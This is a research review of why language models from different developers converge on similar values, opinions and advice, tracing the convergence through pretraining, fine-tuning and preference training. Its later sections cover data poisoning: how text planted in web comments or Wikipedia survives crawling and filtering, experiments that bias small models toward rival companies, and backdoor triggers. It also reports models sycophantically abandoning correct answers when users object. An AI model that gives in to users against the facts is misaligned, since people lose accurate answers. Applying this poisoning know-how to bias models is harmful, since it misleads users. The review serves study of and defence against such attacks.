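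*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found a different pattern when four models voted on the full texts of 5,555 contested resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, Gemini supported most, Claude Sonnet often abstained and DeepSeek opposed more than any other model. Yet when the researchers estimated each model's overall position from its votes, all four were further from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia.

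The same three companies' models thus rated policies lower when they carried Russia's name, but voted more like Russia than like the United States. According to the study, this is because models often support broad principles about aid, development or arms control, which the United States rejects as parts of larger diplomatic packages. Models can share a reaction to a country's name without sharing its rivals' policies, so their answers to one kind of political question don't reliably predict agreement on another.

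### Values in everyday dilemmas

The highest agreement reported in this literature is on everyday dilemmas. Huang and colleagues took 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote possible actions that expressed ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models then chose among four actions in each of 15,000 questions. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, which gave every model a profile of ten numbers.

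The profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, regardless of which country the models came from. Among 47 Americans who answered a sample of the questions, correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

This contrast is less stark than it looks, for two reasons. A profile records an overall mix of values, so two models with identical profiles could still give different advice in many cases. The people's profiles were also much noisier. Each person answered about 107 questions, so chance alone would typically shift the measured share of a value chosen 10% of the time by about 3 percentage points. Most models answered each of the 15,000 questions five times, which reduces this error to almost nothing. People were also inconsistent, choosing the same action only 69% of the time when they saw a question again.

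The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99, so the models rank the values in much the same order as the average person. Unlike individual people, the models hardly depart from that average. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that people's value profiles fell into five broad types, while models grouped tightly at the edge of the human range, though smaller open models were more scattered. The evidence for this grouping comes partly from a two-dimensional plot of ten-dimensional profiles, which can distort distances.

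### How wide a range of claims models make

Agreement about facts matters as well as agreement about values, because people increasingly ask chatbots about topics they would once have looked up on the web. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and historical events in 12 countries, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They used Llama 3.1 70B to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a second program to group two claims together if each implied the other.

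Counting the groups would give a claim that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared a thousand times. The researchers therefore used a measure from ecology, where it describes the variety of species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. Four equally common claims give a diversity of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the diversity is only 2.6. Because a fixed number of claims captures more of a narrow source's range than of a wide one's, the researchers also trimmed the samples so that each covered a similar share of what its source could produce.

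The baseline was up to 40 pages from a Google search for each topic. The search results averaged 3,110 and the most diverse model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more diverse. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes GPT-5 as 18.7% *less* varied, but the correct figure for that comparison is 15.7%. The true gap between search and the models is probably larger, because the search samples covered less of their range than the models' samples did. Models gave more varied claims when they could use retrieved web pages, and smaller models gave more varied claims than larger ones.

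Wright and colleagues found that the range of claims within each model widened from one release to the next in every model family except Qwen. In the embedding study by Patel and colleagues, newer models from different companies gave more similar creative answers. These findings are compatible, because two models can each widen their range while making more of the same claims. Wright and colleagues measured the range within each model, so their study doesn't show how often different models agree. A wider range also doesn't necessarily mean better information, since false and irrelevant claims add to it.

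### Everyday advice

*When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 answers to everyday questions from 65 models by 30 developers. When asked which book would change the user's life, the models named Viktor Frankl's *Man's Search for Meaning* in 73% of answers. They recommended computer science in 90% of answers about what to study, and an index fund in 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000.

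At these rates, a second answer from a randomly chosen model would repeat the book at least 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Telling models to avoid the obvious answer mostly produced a shared second choice, as it did in the one-word census. Specific details about the user's situation changed the answers, as did giving the model a random number to choose with. This is one person's work, and an independent recount of the published data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern. The models had no memory of earlier conversations. In everyday use, such memory might supply details that change the answer.

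A smaller test suggests that Chinese models follow the majority more closely. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) asked 12 models for their top three answers to questions such as what to see in a city, and scored each model on how well its list matched the consensus of the other 11. The five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38, while Mistral, the only European model, scored 0.36. Without DeepSeek, which scored 0.59, the Chinese average falls to 0.44.

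### Shared evidence or company policy

Models might agree because they have learned the same facts and drawn the same sensible conclusion. This is plausible for index funds, which are standard advice for small investors. Research on moral choices also supports this explanation. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) found that models tended to agree with people when the right choice was clear. But in ambiguous cases, where most models were uncertain, a few large commercial models shared clear preferences. Shared evidence does not easily explain these shared preferences, or why models choose the same book out of thousands when asked a question about changing a stranger's life. Nor can evidence alone explain the models' political positions, since Mistral votes yes on 17% of referendums in German and 38% in Italian.

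Models may also agree because their developers chose the same answers. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out that uniform behaviour is the goal in such cases. If several companies separately adopted the same policy, their models would agree without any hidden influence. DeepSeek's positions on China fit this explanation, because Chinese developers must comply with their government's rules on political content.

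*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the difference only slightly. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so these developers probably did not all intend to give their models American values. The values are more likely a by-product of training.

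The studies disagree about which part of training makes models' opinions similar. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, but did not test this. Barmettler argues against this explanation because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers in German. That argument is weak, since Chinese and Western developers can collect the same German and English web pages. Barmettler has better support from earlier studies in which base models started near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions.

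## Open training runs: the stage at which shared answers appear

Researchers can't tell from closed models whether pretraining or later training makes models' opinions alike, because the developers release only the finished product. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 allow a more direct test. The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint, or saved copy, of both models after each stage of later training, which were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning. The base models are also public. Olmo 3 uses the institute's own, and Tulu 3 uses Meta's Llama 3.1. Researchers can ask each checkpoint the same question, see at which stage the answer changes, and search the published training data for a reason.

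Few developers release checkpoints from their training runs. Of the ten series of checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), nine came from the Allen Institute. Most evidence about training stages therefore reflects one institute's methods.

### Long answers after each stage

Fortier and colleagues gave the checkpoints 100 open-ended requests from Infinity-Chat, 50 times each, and measured the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

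| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Each model's answers were already much alike after SFT, though DPO made them a good deal more alike in the Tulu models. Later stages hardly changed which requests got the most uniform answers. The similarity scores compare a model's answers with one another, so they measure how much a model repeats itself rather than how much models from different developers agree. The scores also leave out the base models, which don't reliably follow requests, so they can't show whether SFT created the similarity or revealed what was already there.

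The researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images that the model later favoured for them, so they taught the model the format without giving it the answers. After training, one image was the most common for each of four topics, by varying margins, while metaphors for hope were more mixed. In a version that updated all of the model's weights, 57% of the metaphors for time used a river and 79% of those for nostalgia used a photograph.

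The researchers then added a single metaphor for each test topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share of answers rose from 39% to 69% on average, with a range of 48% to 92% across topics. When the metaphor used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers. The model did not adopt images from food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

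A follow-up experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows that SFT can introduce an answer, although they conclude that it can only amplify a shared one. When they repeated the implausible metaphor for time in the training data, the model learned it after five to seven copies, only about 0.5% to 0.7% of roughly a thousand examples. Commercial sets contain millions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a planted example would need the same number of copies there or the same share of the data.

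### Favourites in base models

Base models can strongly favour certain answers without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked three base models to complete a metaphor, the answers varied widely, but they varied less when the same text followed "Sure! Happy to help.", an opening an assistant might use.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
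| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Base models from three developers thus share a favourite for doubt and for language, which suggests that some agreement between companies begins in pretraining. That agreement may not come from ordinary human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text, and some of that text may have come from other models.

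Later training can change a base model's favourite answer. Llama's favourite image for language changed from a bridge to a map after the format-only training. Prompts can change it too. The base model compared time to a river in 82% of answers when given three well-known metaphors as examples, but in 27% when given three less conventional ones. A base model seems to have several likely answers, and later training and the prompt affect which one dominates.

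Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern when they asked Olmo 2 and Tulu 3 for random choices, such as a digit or the roll of a die. They began the model's reply with one of 100 phrases, such as "Drumroll..." or "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 answers for each. In the base models, the phrase strongly affected which numbers were likely. After SFT, all 100 phrases produced nearly the same mix of numbers, which closely matched the mix that one of the phrases had produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning mostly concentrated the answers further on the same numbers.

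A phrase chosen using one family's base model also predicted the other family's answers after SFT, even though different developers had pretrained the two families. This fits the idea that similar text gives models similar candidate answers. However, Samanta and colleagues picked the closest of 100 distributions, and with that many, one may come close by luck. The pattern also partly failed for random numbers between 1 and 500, where the later stages did not concentrate the answers on the same favourites.

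### One-word answers after each stage

Parikh gave each checkpoint the 96 prompts of the one-word census, 20 times each, to test its agreement with other companies' models. The table shows how often a checkpoint's answer matched the most common answer among the census's 105 models.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
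| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT produced the largest change in all three. Part of this change was the model learning to answer the question, since a base model may continue "Name a tree" with something other than a tree. Parikh therefore also examined the probabilities the models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The base models already ranked the modal answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32B model, SFT left this figure at 68% but raised the modal answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%, so the model gave the answer it already ranked first more consistently.

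"Serendipity" may be an exception. The 32B base model never produced it in 199 attempts at "Pick a word", but it was the most common answer after SFT, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these imitate software tool use, and in them a made-up random-word tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. These examples are a plausible source of the model's answer, but nobody has retrained the model without them to check. They also can't explain the word's popularity in other models, because DPO and reinforcement learning cut its share to 2% in this one, far below the 46% across the panel.

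### Recommendations change during DPO

Parikh's brand study points to a later stage. Parikh traced the panel's move from the named brand, such as Nike, to the picked one, such as Brooks, by giving each checkpoint a list of both brands and a third option and asking which it would pick. The reply began with "I'd pick", and Parikh compared the probabilities of the brands that could follow. The figures below are the picked brand's average share against the named brand, over the 26 categories where the two differ.

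| | Base | After SFT | Change during DPO, in percentage points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 | 7 to 25 |

Reinforcement learning left the preference roughly where DPO had put it.

The result depends partly on the method. When Parikh had Olmo 3 7B write out its picks instead of reading the probabilities, the picked brand's share barely moved during DPO (34% to 36%) and rose to 42% during reinforcement learning. When Parikh asked for a recommendation without giving a list, Olmo 3.1 32B had already shifted during SFT. The two Olmo runs and the Tulu run share much of their recipe, so they are not independent confirmations.

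Olmo 3's DPO data contained almost no direct examples that could have taught it these picks. Parikh searched the 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The preferred answer named the picked brand first in three pairs, and the rejected answer did so in one. The search could have missed indirect associations. Training also changed preferences unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto 5% of the probability as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

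The base models already linked some of the recommended brands with advice. Tulu's base model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. DPO seems to have strengthened an association from pretraining.

### Judge models as a common influence

Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the models used to build the preference pairs. For Tulu 3's pairs, GPT-4o judged answers to about 271,000 requests. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), it rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, following instructions, honesty and truthfulness. None of these criteria is about brands, but a model trained on the pairs could still learn a style of advice that the judge consistently rated higher.

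To test this, Parikh found categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the Tulu base model's favourite, and gave each checkpoint a list with both. DPO moved Tulu's choice towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. This is weak evidence of the judge's influence:

- Parikh queried the current GPT-4o, not the August 2024 version that rated the data.
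- If GPT-4o's favourites are often the whole panel's favourites, the shift may be part of the general move towards those brands, whatever causes it.
- A similar test on Olmo 3 found no clear effect. Parikh used the favourites of Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers in half of Olmo's pairs, and the two Olmo models moved by −4 and +3 points.

An experiment on another trait gives much stronger evidence that preference pairs can teach a model habits that no single pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of the preference examples, and none of those showed the model giving in.

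The cause was which model wrote the preferred answers. In 125,000 of the pairs, Qwen 3 32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to users about 22 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

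A wider mix of models weakened the effect. For another 125,000 of Olmo's pairs, GPT-4.1 had chosen among answers from 23 models. Training on these pairs alone produced less than half the increase. Tulu 3, whose pairs were also chosen by a judge from a pool of answers, became slightly less likely to give in during DPO.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain why variety helps. Suppose a program tries to guess which answer in a pair is the preferred one by looking only at a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. If one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, its accuracy is

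accuracy = ½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two models' answers that have the feature. If 80% of the preferred model's answers use bullet points and 30% of the other's do, the guess is right 75% of the time, so training can reward bullet points instead of quality. With many models in both roles, the differences tend to cancel out. They do not cancel if higher-rated answers tend to have the feature whoever writes them. By the same reasoning, a judge's own taste would not cancel, because the same judge rates every pair.

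Labels and selection can pass a preference to a model even when the judge writes no text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a biased judge choose among a model's own number sequences, which shifted the model's favourite animal, though the results were uneven. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), training on selected pairs from an ordinary preference dataset strengthened a chosen trait, and the effect carried over to different models.

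Reward models may be another shared influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma favour different values, and traced the differences to the base models. Developers who build reward models on the same base model could therefore push their assistants towards similar values, even with separate preference data.

### Why the studies point to different stages

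Differences between the tasks reconcile the findings on metaphors, single words and brands. Naming a tree calls for a typical example, and the base model already ranks the usual one highly, so it only needs to learn to answer the question to produce it. Picking a running shoe requires judging which option is better, and DPO trains the model on judgements of that kind.

A comparison across 23 everyday categories supports this directly. In these categories, the panel gave one answer when asked to name something and another when asked to choose. Parikh measured how far the word "choose" moved the checkpoints towards the panel's chosen answer. DPO strengthened this effect in all three runs, multiplying the odds by about 1.5 in Olmo 3 7B, 1.1 in Tulu 3 8B and 1.2 in Olmo 3.1 32B. DPO mattered more here than in the census, which used the same models and type of category but did not ask for a choice.

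A model can also repeat itself more while agreeing less with the panel. During DPO, the 8B Tulu model's long answers became more similar to one another, while its one-word answers became slightly less similar to the panel's.

The training data matter as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model. It measured how much each post-training stage changed the variety in meaning among 16 answers to the same request, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

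| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's SFT data came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and trained on more varied data, including answers from several GPT models. This restored some of the lost variety and left more for DPO to remove. The stage of Olmo 3 7B that Parikh and Fortier and colleagues call SFT therefore includes two rounds of training on other developers' outputs. The version without SFT or DPO kept nearly all of its variety, so further training does not always narrow a model's answers.

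*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the effect to DPO instead, based on Zephyr, which Hugging Face built on a Mistral base model. The share of questions for which all ten answers were essentially the same rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4% after DPO. But the average number of different answers out of ten fell about equally at both stages, from 9.3 to 8.6 after SFT and 8.0 after DPO. Even within one model, which stage seems responsible depends on the measure used.

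None of these experiments traced political opinions, so they don't settle the dispute between Barmettler and Mazeika and colleagues. But they show that the two positions may be compatible, because pretraining can make an answer likely and later training can determine whether the model gives it.

### What this means for a planted preference

Text planted in pretraining data would be most likely to change a model's answers if it supported an answer that was already likely. In the metaphor experiment, one added example greatly increased the frequency of the image the model already used most, while an implausible image needed several. That experiment added its examples during SFT, so it only suggests what planted web text might do during pretraining.

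The kind of association may matter too. DPO tended to raise brands that were less obvious to the base model, although the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23). Text that merely made a brand famous might therefore change which brand a model names but not which one it recommends, whereas text presenting the brand as an expert's choice would be closer to the associations that DPO strengthened.

If several companies used the same judge to rate their preference data, a bias in that judge could push all their models the same way, even if the companies had not collected the same web text. The Allen Institute used OpenAI models to judge Tulu 3's pairs and about half of Olmo 3's. The 8-point shift in Tulu is consistent with such an influence, but nobody planted a preference in GPT-4o to see whether it would spread.

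An investigator could also miss a preference that arrived this way. Searching the preference data for the brand's name might find almost nothing, as Parikh's search did for brands that models had come to recommend. Removing suspicious examples may not remove the preference either. Blank and colleagues used a method designed to find the examples responsible for a behaviour and removed the 60,000 it ranked highest, but Olmo still gave in to users as often as before.

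## Web comments: how planted text could reach several developers' training data

Planted web text can directly bias several companies' models only if it enters each company's pretraining data. Common Crawl is the most likely shared source, since it supplies nearly all the documents in the open collections that Graf and colleagues examined, including Dolma 3, which was used to train Olmo 3. But developers filter Common Crawl differently, and large companies also run their own crawlers, so two developers that both use it can still train on different text.

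### How much text open collections share

Teams that filter Common Crawl separately still keep many of the same pages. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared open collections in several languages. FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which independent teams built, shared 13.3 million Turkish documents (9.19 billion tokens), 6.6 million Arabic documents and 1.8 million Hindi documents.

The overlap is far from complete. *FinGPT* (2023) compared two Finnish collections that drew on different sets of Common Crawl snapshots and used different filters. The larger collection contained 65% of the web addresses in the smaller one, while the smaller contained 29% of those in the larger. The text of shared pages also differed somewhat. In a sample of these pages, 73% of the five-word sequences in the smaller collection's version also appeared in the larger's, and 84% of those in the larger's version appeared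 in the smaller's. One team's software may therefore keep part of a page, such as a comment, that another team's drops.

Developers can also reuse a finished collection, in which case they share its filters. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, an open collection, came from C4, an older selection from Common Crawl. C4's documents made up only 0.04% of another collection, mC4-en, whose makers had started from a larger set of the same crawls. If mC4-en, which is about ten times the size of C4, had included all of C4, the share would have been about 10%. The two teams may have cleaned the same pages differently, so the texts no longer matched.

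A separate crawl can overlap even less with existing collections. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a crawl of German academic websites in which 88% of the documents had no likely near-duplicate in the German collections it was compared with. This crawl collected long academic documents that broad crawls largely miss, so two general-purpose crawls would probably overlap more.

### What companies disclose

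The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and enforcement began in August 2026. These summaries show that some competing companies use Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists it as a source of text, as does Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Chinese developer MiniMax lists it for its M3 model.

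Other companies name no public dataset. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, refers to publicly available websites and to Google's own crawlers. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) are similarly general. For its V4 model, DeepSeek mentions public information on the internet and licensed data.

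Even the companies that name Common Crawl do not disclose how much of it they use. According to Spain's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), a developer is supposed to name any dataset that makes up more than 3% of its public data of one type, such as text. Common Crawl could therefore supply 4% of OpenAI's public text or 90%. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group that grades the summaries, reports that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the websites it crawls. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and lists 46 models for which AIAL believes a required summary is missing.

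Companies can also select different pages from the same archive. OpenAI says it takes steps to apply website owners' opt-outs from its crawler, GPTBot, to public datasets too, so its version of Common Crawl may lack sites that another company keeps. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that the company processed all the model's data itself and used no open training datasets for pretraining. This rules out a shared ready-made dataset such as FineWeb, but Microsoft's data could still include many of the same web pages as its competitors' data.

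### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues measured how often text in a public comment would end up in a training collection. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

To estimate the first, they searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments in saved copies of these pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. They converted the pages to plain text with a program used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, then used Dolma 3's filters to select which pages to keep.

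| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages (0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471). Multiplying that by 0.034 and 0.719 gives the final figure of 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

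The filters evaluate whole pages and do not check for planted text, so a short comment has little influence on the result. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from 5.5%. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds to help them survive, but this made no significant difference either.

The 0.13% estimate is probably too high for real comments. It counts every page with comment software, but the paper's breakdown by software type shows that fewer than a quarter of those pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. Some websites also block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show. For commercial models, the estimate could be too high or too low, because their developers' crawlers and filters are not public. If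 a developer removed comments before extracting the text, the figure for its models would be zero.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini and found that a claim that one company is better than another remained in 65.3% of the rewritten documents, while the trigger phrase for a backdoor remained in only 6.7%. Rewriting therefore protects much less against a planted preference than against text that depends on an exact string of characters.

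### Why advertisements did not get through

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on many websites, but Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in the pages they examined. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs any of the page's code. Automated advertisements are missing from the saved page because an advertising network chooses them only after that code runs. Of about a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

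Some crawlers do run the code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser. Most slots then filled, but 75.9% of them held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's suggested topics and stray code. The researchers excluded from the study sponsored articles and other advertisements that the website's owner places directly, and these could still enter training data.

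### How planted text changed small models

In their experiment with rival companies, Graf and colleagues used three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short texts that favoured the first company for various reasons. They mixed 40 of these into Dolma 3 web text at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of all tokens, and kept the other 20 for testing. They then pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, and put them through SFT on ordinary data with no planted text.

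A model's score was the share of tests in which it preferred the sentence praising the favoured company. Models trained without planted text scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how much planted text at the 0.1% rate raised the score.

| Model size | Base model, in percentage points | After SFT, in percentage points | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
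| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The effect on base models hardly depended on size, but SFT removed more of it in larger models. When less text was planted, a somewhat larger share of the effect remained after SFT. A hundredth as much planted text raised the largest model's score by 11.2 points before SFT, and 2.3 points of that increase (21%) remained afterward.

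These results come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Plain text without speaker labels affected the base models almost as strongly. After SFT, however, it had effectively no effect (0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest), while text labelled only "Q" and "A" still had an effect of 2 to 3 points in both.

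Part of the drop after SFT may come from a change in the test's layout. The researchers tested each base model in the same layout as its planted text, but tested every model in a chat layout after SFT. A model may have kept an association that the chat layout was less likely to bring out.

### What this implies for larger models

The trend suggests that ordinary SFT might remove most of a planted preference from a large model, but it can't be confidently extended to commercial models, which have far more than 1.3 billion weights. Even within the experiment, the decline was not smooth, since the 1.3-billion model kept more of the effect than the 709-million one. The models also did not go through DPO or reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken an association. The score compares the probabilities of two prepared sentences, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would recommend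 Boeing in answer to an open question.

It is also unclear whether the effect depends on the share of planted text or the number of copies. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so larger models were trained on more planted text at the same rate. If each text has about 50 tokens, a rate of 0.001% means roughly 500 copies for the smallest model and 10,000 for the largest. This may be why the effect on base models at that rate grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2.

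For Olmo 3, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, the same rate would mean more than a million copies. Only a very large campaign could reach that share of the training data, but far fewer copies might be enough if the effect depends on their number instead. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 documents could plant a backdoor regardless of the size of the model or its training data. But a backdoor uses a rare trigger phrase, so no other text contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a preference for Boeing competes with everything else on the web about Boeing and Airbus.

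In one experiment, models preferred false answers less often when a larger share of the training statements were true. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when 50% were false, and more than 55% when at least 90% were false.

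The largest of these models, with 7 billion weights, reached the highest rate of false answers, about 64%, so size alone gave no protection. However, the extra training consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts, a much higher concentration than web comments could provide.

### How much a shared crawl links two developers

The figures from HalfLife can show how a shared crawl increases the chance that two developers train on the same planted text. If every page with comments carried the text, a million pages from the crawl would include 34,000 with the text, and it would survive extraction on about 24,400 of them. Two developers who use the same crawl and extraction program but filter independently would each keep 5.5% of these, or about 1,345 pages.

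Of the 1,345 pages in the first developer's collection, the second developer also keeps 5.5%, or 74. If the two collections had nothing to do with each other, the second would contain only 0.13% of those pages, or 1.8. A copy found in one collection is therefore about 41 times as likely to be in the other:

0.055 / (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) = 1 / (0.034 × 0.719) ≈ 41

Most of this increase occurs because comment text can only be on a page that has comments, which alone makes a copy 29 times as likely to be in the second collection (1 / 0.034). The shared extraction program accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4. Even with the 41-fold increase, 94.5% of the copies in one collection would still be missing from the other.

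Common filters make much more difference in absolute terms.

| What the two developers share | Chance that a copy in one collection is also in the other | Compared with no connection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13% | 1 |
| Crawl and extraction program | 5.5% | 41 times |
| The same, plus rule-based and language filters | 47% | 350 times |
| Everything, including the quality filter | 100% | 740 times |

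Real developers are probably between the second row and the last. Filters from separate teams aren't independent, because the teams all want to remove spam and keep readable prose. The 65% and 29% overlaps between the Finnish collections were well above 5.5%, although those collections also used different snapshots. Two developers that both train on FineWeb would be in the last row for that part of their data.

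Separate crawls make it less likely that both developers collect the same comment, but they don't remove the connection, because any crawler can find a comment that is still on the page. Suppose the second developer's crawler visits a random half of the pages and uses the same extraction program. The chance that it also has a given copy falls from 5.5% to 2.75%, but its chance of having a copy from any random page also halves, so the ratio between the two is still 41. The connection weakens if a website's owner blocks one of the crawlers or deletes the comment between their visits.

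For a message repeated on many pages, overlap matters less than these ratios suggest. In the example, each developer has about 1,345 copies of the text, and they share only 74 of those pages, so both models could learn the same preference mostly from different pages. Overlap matters more for text that appears on only a few pages, because the second developer may have no other copy.

### Edits to Wikipedia

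Wikipedia is a much smaller source than web comments, with 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but developers seldom leave it out. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) point out in *Small edits, large models* that many well-known training collections include it and that several give it two to five times its natural weight. An edit that stays in an article can therefore reach several developers' training data with little risk of being filtered out.

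The study examined 125 edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles. These volunteers add sourced information about animal welfare, for example to articles about restaurant chains. They deliberately make the topic more prominent, but their edits are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so the edits are closer to ordinary advocacy than to the invented claims in the experiment by Graf and colleagues.

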